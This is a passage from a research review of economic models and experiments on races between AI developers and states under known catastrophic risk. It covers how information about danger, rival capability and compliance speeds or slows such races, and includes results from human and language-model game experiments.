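In Tan's model, fear can even speed up the race. A player that thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, worth D × (π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>). If D is 100 and the probabilities of safety differ by ten percentage points, this adds 10 to the value of winning. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as developers who have justified racing in this way. If both rivals race for this reason, at least one is wrong, because they can't each be safer than the other. Misjudged risk can therefore contribute to racing even in this model, which seemed to exclude it.

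Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to deploy first in Tan's model. If the loser gets a share S of the value of safe AGI, a player deploys first only when V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that rises without limit as S approaches one half.

### How much speed competition adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and coordinating. In its model, three labs move from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Going faster improves a lab's odds of winning the prize and brings the prize sooner, but leaves less time for safety research to make later systems less dangerous.

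Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the journey takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Situation | Length of the journey | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
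| One common rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row maximizes the labs' joint payoff, with no weight on anyone else's welfare. All three labs know they would be better off under it, but each would gain by breaking it.

Two forces keep them from that pace. Each lab bears only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, and each can take the prize from the others by arriving earlier. Which force matters more depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk. If each lab first has to count the full hazard it creates, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent. The two forces multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger also gives too much weight to the prize.

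Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would go exactly as fast as they do in the scenario, so the 18 months are built into the model rather than predicted by it. The model is more useful for showing what changes labs' behaviour when their knowledge stays the same. For example, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, each would bear all of the hazard its research added, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Real open-source releases fall well short of that because they come late, leave some research private and also help foreign rivals.

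Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues about the effect of one lab's restraint. If one of three evenly matched labs slows a little, its rivals slow too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. If one lab slows all the way to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way in Gan's main example.

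In both Gan's and Tan's models, no player can offer to slow down for as long as the others do, and this restriction matters a great deal. Gan's labs can't make the offer because they fix their research shares at the start and keep them.

### When a rival can see you stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop. Stopping is permanent, and the other firm sees it immediately. Only developing more advanced technology adds danger, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep earning profits from the technology they already have.

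Under these conditions the race ends by a definite point, even without a treaty. When a firm's rival has just stopped, advancing a little further would raise the firm's profits by some percentage, at some risk of disaster. The gain is worth the risk early on but not later. At the point where the two balance, a firm can safely stop first, because it knows that its rival would then have no reason to continue alone. The firms may still take the technology further than a monopolist would have.

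The result depends on how quickly each firm detects that the other has stopped, and on how much they trust each other. If detection is too slow, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. If each firm suspects strongly enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. The firm that stops second ends up ahead, so faster detection gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. When trust is moderate, faster detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, although even faster detection restores it.

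### Three ranges of danger

The assumption that stops are permanent is a strong one, since a company that pauses can usually start again. Gan describes a later model by the same two economists in which firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises.

The threshold is the most advanced AI that anyone can build without risking disaster. It rises at speed g, which is below 1, and each firm can advance at any speed up to 1. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. Once the frontier passes the threshold, disaster strikes at some rate per unit of time, called the hazard, which may grow as the frontier moves further ahead. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, so they grow at α − β when two equally capable firms both advance at full speed.

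Suppose both firms are level and exactly at the threshold. They can pace, moving together at speed g, so that their profits grow at g(α − β) and they are never in danger. Or they can race at full speed, so that their profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. If the hazard is a constant λ, the discount rate is r and profits start at 1 a year, these choices are worth:

- pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
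- racing together: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing, and λ is the yearly chance of losing everything, which pacing avoids. If the hazard rises during the race, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. With g at 0.5 and α − β at 0.10, pacing together is better once the effective hazard reaches 5 percent a year.

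This comparison shows what the two firms would choose if they decided jointly. When each decides for itself, the outcome depends on two equilibrium cutoffs. The lower one also happens to be 5 percent. Below it, pacing can't last, because a firm can break away and guarantee itself at least what it would get from a mutual race. Above it, pacing together is an equilibrium, but so is racing together.

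Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the effective hazard exceeds an upper cutoff of (1 − g)α. A firm slightly ahead of a racing rival can slow to the pace of the threshold and keep the frontier safe until the rival catches up, but it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth during that time. The harm from the rival's progress doesn't affect this choice, because the rival advances at full speed either way. If α is 0.20 and β is 0.10, the upper cutoff is 10 percent.

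| Effective hazard | What both firms prefer | Equilibrium from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing together | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% a year | Pacing together | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing together | Pacing only |

In the middle range, the firms are in a stag hunt. The width of this range is (1 − g)β, so it depends on how much a rival's progress hurts. If α were 0.50 and β 0.40, the firms would still prefer pacing at any hazard of 5 percent or more, but they could stay stuck in a race at any hazard up to 25 percent.

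The firms in the bottom range are getting what they want, and neither would sign an agreement to pace, even though this range looks like the clearest case of the incentive diagnosis. They knowingly accept a hazard of 4 percent a year, which adds up to a one in three chance of disaster over ten years, because they would lose only their future profits while everyone else would bear the rest of the harm.

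### Progress behind closed doors

AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of an advance only months later. Suppose each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed deployment lag. Either firm can then race in secret while the other keeps a slower pace, and by the time the slower firm notices, it can't catch up.

With the numbers above and a discount rate of 20 percent, firms facing an effective hazard of 6 percent a year can sustain pacing only if the lag is shorter than about 17 months. At 5.5 percent, the limit is about 8 months. With a longer lag, the firms are nearly in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would cheat if it knew its rival was pacing. They already understand the danger, so learning more about it won't help them. An outside evaluator working inside each company could help by informing each firm of the other's progress sooner.

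Above 10 percent, pacing is an equilibrium whatever the lag, but a mutual race is also possible if there is any lag. A firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival will advance the frontier without it.

### Two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 study for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon model a race between two countries, such as the United States and China. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates reaches AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half.

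A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the resulting gain is greater than the shared cost, or

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 20 percent, the gain is 2.4. If c is below 2.4, both countries accelerate even though they agree exactly about the danger. If c is above 2.4, they are in a stag hunt.

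The pacing model doesn't produce a true prisoner's dilemma as long as the firms can see each other, whereas RAND's countries choose once, without knowing each other's choice. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Careful development can then be worthwhile if it brings better returns before AGI.

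The stability of restraint depends heavily on how long the countries expect to wait for AGI. When c is 1, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 1.4 if AGI arrives. Suppose also that each country commits to one pace until then. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent a round, restraint is stable as long as its interim returns exceed those of accelerating alone by at least 0.16 a round. If the chance is 50 percent, they have to exceed them by at least 1.4. An agreement that works while AGI looks distant may therefore collapse as AGI approaches. But if c is greater than 2.4, the agreement becomes easier to keep as AGI approaches, because the danger then outweighs the prize.

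Countries can also attack each other's projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow most by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. New weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike make the rivalry in the model worse. Adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

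### Where the truth would be enough

All these models assume that rivals are fully informed, so they can show that informed rivals may race but not that today's rivals are informed. They also assume that a disaster would hit everyone, so that leaving the race offers no protection. This second assumption is reasonable for extinction but less so for an accident that ruins only the company responsible.

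The models' results depend heavily on the assumption of self-interest, which most of them define narrowly. In the pacing model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, but its directors would also lose their lives. If the directors regarded disaster as twice as bad as losing those profits, pacing together would become preferable at a risk of 2.5 percent a year instead of 5.

Suppose both firms believe the effective hazard is 3 percent a year, and then both learn the real figure. If it is 4 percent, they keep racing. If it is 7 percent, they have a reason to pace, but each also needs grounds to expect that the other will. If it is 12 percent, correct beliefs are enough to make them pace, provided they can see each other's progress as it happens. If only the leading firm learns the real figure, the benefit is temporary. With g at 0.5, a lead worth one year of full-speed progress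 lasts two years once the leader slows to the pace of safety, and then its uninformed rival moves ahead.

Even when both firms learn the truth, they may learn it too late to stop racing. In the pacing model, systems already past the threshold remain dangerous while the firms wait for safety to catch up. With a constant hazard of 12 percent and the other numbers unchanged, firms that have raced past the threshold for about three years would have to wait another three years to be safe again. Faced with that wait, both firms judge that they do better by continuing to race.

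## Models of which information slows a race and which speeds it up

Developers and states can learn more about the danger, or about how capable a rival is, what it believes, or whether it is keeping a promise to hold back. Some of this knowledge can slow a race and some can speed it up. Two rivals that agree exactly about the danger may take far greater risks once each learns how close the other is in capability.

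### Learning that the race is close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so if a team wins with a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that hurts every team equally. All the teams know this.

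A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the gap between them is Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard will overtake if e × s is greater than Δ. The most safety the leader can afford without losing its lead is therefore

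s = Δ / e,

or full safety if the gap is at least e.

When enmity is 0.8, the leader's capability is 1.5 and the laggard's is 1.4, the gap is 0.1 and the leader can choose a safety of only 0.125, which means an 88 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the laggard would do better to win with a safety of just under 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4 to it, than to let the leader win, which is worth only 0.1. But if the laggard's capability is 0.5, the gap is 1 and the leader can be perfectly safe.

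If each team knows only its own capability, the leader can't adjust its safety level to the size of its lead. In a two-team race, the leader's equilibrium safety is its capability divided by 1 + e, which is 0.83 here whatever the rival's capability.

| Laggard's capability | Gap | Risk if each team knows only its own capability | Risk if each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 17% | 88% |
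| 0.5 | 1.0 | 17% | 0% |

The same kind of information makes one race five times as dangerous and the other safe. If capabilities range up to 2, the average risk over all possible pairs of capabilities is zero when teams know neither capability, 27 percent when each team knows only its own, and 35 percent when each knows both. In 2013, Armstrong and his colleagues thought AI developers were close to not knowing their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is less true now that developers can compare their systems on public tests.

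Openness about capabilities raises the risk here mainly because the teams are hostile. With an enmity of 0.2 instead of 0.8, knowing both teams' capabilities lowers the average risk from 12 to 10 percent. Above an enmity of about 0.29, it raises the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so the winner can be reckless only if both teams are weak. When teams know both capabilities, the winner is reckless if the race is close. As µ grows, capability matters more relative to corner-cutting, and two weak teams become much rarer than two closely matched ones.

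Rivals could reduce their enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this model a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner had to give half its prize to causes that both teams valued as much as their own success, the effective enmity in the example would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The closely chased leader could then double its safety, though only to 0.25. Larger pledges increase safety further, and with some of them firms are both fully safe and better off. Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to leave such a pact after learning one another's capabilities, so they could sign it before anyone knows how close the race is.

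### When a small lead is not enough

In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, the slightest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption and reach a more favourable view of openness. They model two states, and the probability that a state wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is its score minus its rival's and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 5, a lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time. At m = 50, it wins 99 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

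Solving it for the same two pairs, with an enmity of 0.8 and both capabilities public, gives these risks:

| Gap | Risk if any lead wins | Risk if m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 6% |

The close race becomes much safer because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory, but the lopsided race becomes slightly more dangerous because the weaker, less careful state can now win by luck.

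Publishing capabilities therefore lowers the risk when states discover they are far apart, because they compete less, and raises it when they discover they are close, because they cut back on safety. Which effect is stronger depends on m, the measure of how strongly a lead determines who wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95 percent, so openness can reduce the risk even when a lead strongly affects who wins.

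As luck plays a larger part in who wins, rivals that know they are level become cautious faster than rivals that don't know each other's capabilities. Level rivals cut corners to gain a small advantage, and they stop once small advantages matter less. When capabilities are secret, most of the risk comes from states that know they are weak and gamble in case the rival is ahead. A larger role for luck changes their behaviour only slowly. A state can also gamble because it wrongly thinks it is behind, as the United States did when it overestimated the Soviet missile force.

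Learning how to build the technology can make a race more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium an atomic bomb would need ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast how long the work would take. They greatly increased spending on the bomb, while the share spent on safety began to fall. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness (m), although the war gave officials other reasons for haste and secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can lead states to take risks that gain them little.

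It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. Much recent progress in AI has come from scaling up and refining known methods, which suggests that m is fairly high and that showing rivals they are level is somewhat dangerous. In Gan's model, publishing the methods themselves slows the race because no lab can get ahead, whereas rivals can learn from a published test score how far ahead a lab is but not how to catch up.

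### Relying on the other side's safety

So far only the winner's safety has affected the risk. In a real AI race, companies that end up losing will also have tested and released powerful systems along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average,

γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety,

where γ is between one half and 1.

When γ is below 1, each state has a reason to free-ride, because its precautions partly benefit its rival if the rival wins, and its own victory depends partly on the rival's precautions. If two states don't know even their own capabilities, their equilibrium safety is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), unless they were already so cautious that they remain fully safe. With an enmity e of 0.9 and γ of 0.5, the multiplier is 0.55, so each state cuts its safety by 45 percent even though it understands the danger perfectly.

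The risk also rises as γ falls when states know only their own capabilities, and when they know each other's too. This is because a lower γ makes the loser's choices affect the risk, and the loser is more likely to be the weaker state, which usually takes less care. Giving the states more information about each other does not remove this problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest identifying states that are too far behind to win and offering them shared technology or payments in exchange for staying out of the race.

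### Learning about the danger

Economists disagree about whether news of greater danger slows a race. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, safety rises, or at least doesn't fall, as the average damage from a disaster increases, whatever the states know about each other's capabilities. In Tan's model, the same news has almost no effect. Tan applies this to a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that might frighten developers into cooperating as Chernobyl frightened the nuclear industry. He predicts that a warning shot would not slow a winner-takes-all race, and might speed it up, unless it led governments to make developers liable for harm or made the winner share the prize.

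The two models disagree because they give the players different choices. In the first, a state can make its system a little safer by accepting a slightly lower chance of winning. Tan's players can't make their own system safer and decide only when to deploy it, so a player that becomes more afraid has no useful way to respond. Actual developers can take precautions, so the first model fits them better as long as the known precautions work. If nobody knows how to make a system safe without sacrificing too much, Tan's model fits better.

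It also matters whether the news concerns the AI that already exists or the next step. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after everyone has stopped, as it would if existing systems could cause a catastrophe at any time. A firm that is level with its rival then has reason to stop only when

growth in profits ≤ growth in risk / (discount rate + existing risk).

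Suppose the discount rate is 10 percent and each further year of development permanently adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk. If existing systems are safe, the firm has reason to stop once another year of progress would raise its profits by 20 percent or less. If it learns that existing systems already carry a risk of 10 percent a year, it will continue until the gain falls to 10 percent, because it has less to protect when it may lose everything anyway. The race therefore lasts longer when firms learn that existing systems are more dangerous than they thought, and ends sooner when they learn that the next system would add more risk than they expected.

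### Warnings from a competitor

A developer will often be the first to discover a danger, but its rivals have good reason to doubt its warnings, because a lab that persuades a competitor to slow down gains an advantage whether or not the danger is real. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines two labs that each have a private warning system. Each lab decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

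In one result, which the paper calls a hysteresis trap, each lab requires too much evidence before it will act because it fears losing its place in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. Such a lab may already believe the evidence but be reluctant to fall behind by acting on it. From outside, it looks unconvinced, so someone who attributes the race to misjudged risk might try to persuade it with more evidence.

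The other result is that a lab that shows only its most alarming evidence, to make a warning look more severe, can destroy trust in the evidence it shares. In a made-up example, a lab puts the chance that the next generation of AI is dangerous at 20 percent. A test detects real danger 90 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time. If a rival runs the test once and reports whatever it finds, an alarm should raise the lab's estimate to 69 percent. Now suppose the rival runs ten independent tests of this kind and shows only the most alarming result. Even if the AI is safe, there is a 65 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so the lab's estimate should rise only to 28 percent. The rival shows a genuine result in both cases, but if the lab can't tell how many tests the rival ran, it will discount honest warnings too.

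According to the model, a warning is most credible when the lab that receives it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. One likely reason is that the lab would soon catch an exaggeration. But labs that can nearly reproduce each other's results are probably close in capability, and close rivals have the most reason to cut corners. A lab with a long lead can stop for a time without losing it, but its rivals may be years away from being able to check its reason for stopping.

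An outside evaluator with access to both labs could break this link by letting the lab that is behind trust the result without first catching up. The evaluator would have to publish every test, including those with reassuring results. The paper also proposes a simplified way to score early warnings, starting from a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI that schemes against its developers.

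Even when a rival fully believes a warning, a state learns little from this about what the rival will do. In an extension of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state chooses less safety when it expects its opponent to care less about disaster. They also suggest, without modelling it, that a state might cut corners just because it thinks its rival sees the race as highly decisive. Learning a rival's true beliefs helps when those beliefs turn out to favour caution.

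### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Information about compliance is useful only if it covers the behaviour that creates the danger. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such audits do not slow the race, because they do not reduce what each lab gains by going faster. Inspectors also have to see inside the labs, because of the deployment lags that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

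*Racing to Ruin* gives a numerical example of how fast detection has to be before it helps. The danger is extreme, and each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If the model's unit of time is a year, firms can still agree to stop together when they take more than about 2.3 years on average to notice a stop. With a delay between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because a firm now loses little by waiting to see whether its rival stops. Once the delay is shorter than seven months, stopping first is worth the risk, since a willing rival will soon follow.

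The table brings these conditions together with those from the models of perceived risk.

| Information about | Slows the race if | Has no effect or speeds it up if |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Developers can buy safety, or would stop if their rivals did | Each expects the other to go ahead regardless, or existing systems are already very dangerous |
| The rival's capability | The gap is large, or small leads often lose | The rivals are hostile and close, and small leads usually win |
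| The rival's beliefs | The rival also fears the danger, and each prefers restraint if the other holds back | The rival is careless, or either would race even against a rival that had stopped |
| The rival's compliance | Each side can quickly see a stop and has reason to match it | The checks leave out speed, or make it cheap to wait for the other to stop first |

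## Experiments and war games on racing under known risks

The players in the models above work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Real people may do neither, so researchers have put them into small races and told them the risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) came closest to simulating an AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited volunteers online, paired them at random and gave each a company to run in a race for "technological supremacy".

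### A race for two pounds

In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it one and a half. Players also earned a few points, worth two pence each, in every round. The table gives A's points.

| Points in one round | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
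| **A plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player won 50 if they were level. Only a player who finished first or level could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their points, including those from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

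Suppose the maximum is 90 percent, the race lasts nine rounds (the expected length) and B always plays Safe. If A does the same, A gets 9 points from the rounds and 50 for the tie, which makes 59. If A plays Unsafe just once, A finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. A's points then come to 8 + 2.4 + 100 = 110.4. The risk of losing them is 90 percent × 1/9, or 10 percent, so A can expect 0.9 × 110.4, or about 99. B faces the same temptation, which gives A these expected payoffs:

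| Nine rounds at 90% maximum risk | B always plays Safe | B plays Unsafe once |
|---|---|---|
| **A always plays Safe** | 59 | 9 |
| **A plays Unsafe once** | 99 | 54 |

If these are the only two options, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither is misinformed about anything.

If both players choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect about 7 points at a maximum risk of 90 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 61 at 10 percent. At 10 percent, each player can therefore expect slightly more points when both race in every round than when both show restraint.

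Which strategy pays best also depends on whether the rival retaliates. Fernández Domingos and Han compare four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. At 90 percent risk, the only equilibrium is for both players to open with Safe and then copy each other. At 10 and 60 percent, both open with Unsafe. If people closely followed what paid best, Unsafe play should have fallen sharply between 60 and 90 percent.

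### What the players did

It did not collapse. The main regressions cover 338 participants in 172 pairs and 2,888 choices, starting from the second round.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses, which the data did not support. They predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose it. They measured that attitude by having each participant pick one of six coin-flip gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

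Unsafe play was about eight percentage points higher in the 10 percent version, which they added later. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the main regressions. It is also hard to interpret because the three versions ran at different times with rather different people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version.

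At 90 percent, players took far more risk than the temptation to play Unsafe once can explain. Someone who chooses Unsafe in 56 percent of the rounds and wins has a 51 percent chance of losing everything. Against a rival who always plays Safe, playing Unsafe in five of nine rounds earns an expected 58 points, slightly less than never playing it. Some players probably raced because they expected their rivals to. Others may have miscalculated, because even though all of them had passed a test on the rules, planning a race around a risk formula is harder than understanding it.

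After the two hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for what did predict Unsafe choices. They used logistic regression, in which each coefficient corresponds to a factor that multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice. These are the main results from their fullest regression:

| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was Unsafe (own last move Safe) | 0.607 | 1.8 | 0.002 |
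| Each step ahead, after both played Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 | 0.048 |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if own last move was Unsafe | 0.466 | 1.6 | 0.011 |
| Own first move was Unsafe | 0.217 | 1.2 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

The rival's last move is the strongest of these predictors. Its coefficient is 0.832 in a simpler regression without interactions between the predictors, which means that a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option chooses Unsafe about 70 percent of the time after the rival has done so.

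Part of this pattern may reflect general recklessness rather than a reaction to the rival, since two reckless players who ignored each other would also play Unsafe after Unsafe. In the preregistered regression, which allows each pair its own general level of recklessness, the coefficient on the rival's last move is only 0.282 (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han caution against treating any of these associations as causal.

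The evidence linking falling behind to Unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who are ahead tend to play Unsafe less, but mainly when both players have just played Safe. If the leader's last move was Unsafe and the rival's was Safe, the two position coefficients sum to +0.17, so a bigger lead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. In the simpler regression, which averages over these situations, the effect of position is close to zero.

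Players who opened with Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it later, with a coefficient of 0.291 before controlling for what happened in between. This could reflect temperament or an early guess about what kind of rival they had. Most of the variation from round to round remains unexplained.

### The same race with language models

It is easier to check whether a language model can do the calculations than whether a person can. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the race with AI players in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They first used 685 answers to questions about the game to test whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow it.

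| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Scoring a finished race | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state of a race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about the rules almost perfectly but could rarely work out their consequences. It dates from 2024 and is far weaker than today's leading models, so its mistakes don't show what those models can calculate. They do show that a player can pass a test on the rules without understanding its own position, which may also have been true of some human players.

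To help the model with the arithmetic, Pham and colleagues then ran 30 races in which it saw a card listing the correct points, progress and added risk for every combination of moves in the current round. It chose Unsafe 60.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.0 percent in 30 matching races without the card. The confidence intervals overlap, so the increase may be due to chance, but the card didn't make the model noticeably more careful. Its average payoff hardly changed. Only 3.3 percent of its first-round choices differed, and most of the divergence came later, as each changed move altered the rest of the race.

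A likely reason is that the card covered one round at a time. Within a single round, Unsafe always earns more and moves faster, and a player sees a reason for restraint only by considering the whole race. Accurate advice about the next step, including advice from an AI, could therefore encourage a developer to race rather than slow down.

The model's choices also depended on how the game was presented. Pham and colleagues replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and told the story of the race in several different ways. Some of the stories changed how the model played when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe, although the game was identical. The model had also failed a separate comprehension test for these races, so its choices in them are weak evidence of how it strategizes.

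Seven newer models played the original two-player race, and their choices varied widely. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent, GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. A model whose average is close to the human one does not necessarily play like a person. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but the best predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the maximum risk for two Gemini models.

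In races with three to five players, the effect of falling behind depended on the prompt. With no personality assigned, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt gave it a strong taste for risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Simulations with language models are therefore poor substitutes for experiments on people, and a model's average rate of Unsafe play doesn't reliably show how cautious it would be in another setting.

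### When everyone shares the danger

In the race run by Fernández Domingos and Han, a setback hurts only the player who suffers it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt the losers and people who never entered the race. This difference could make people more careful or less. They might take more care with other people's lives than with their own two pounds. But players in the experiment can escape the danger by losing, which gives them a reason to hold back that a shared danger would remove. When the risk of a setback is 90 percent, a player who finishes half a step behind an all-out racer earns about 17 points in nine rounds, while a player who draws level with one earns about 7.

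The players also saw the exact risk on the screen in every round. The experiment can therefore show that people race without being misled about the danger, but it can't show how much real-world racing comes from false beliefs. To learn that, researchers would have to give some players a wrong figure and then correct it, for one player in some pairs and for both in others.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a 2008 climate game in which players shared a known risk. Six players started with €40 each and had ten rounds to put €120 into a common fund. If they fell short, they had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of losing whatever they had kept. At 90 percent, a player in a failing group who had given nothing could expect to keep €4, while everyone in a group that shared the cost equally would keep €20. Still, only about half the groups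 reached the target at that risk. At 10 percent, giving nothing was worth €36 on average, so a group did better by knowingly taking the risk than by meeting the target.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

Groups in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) did much better when players knew exactly how much restraint was enough. The experiment put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 each and up to 10 more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a large sum. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made individual pledges, but neither was binding.

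There were ten groups in each of four versions.

| Chips needed | Loss if the group falls short | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when groups were unsure of the threshold for disaster, but not when they were unsure only of how bad the disaster would be. Of the 20 groups in the last two rows, 16 bought so few chips that disaster was certain, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80 percent. These 20 groups had proposed higher targets than the groups that succeeded, but most of their members bought less than they had pledged.

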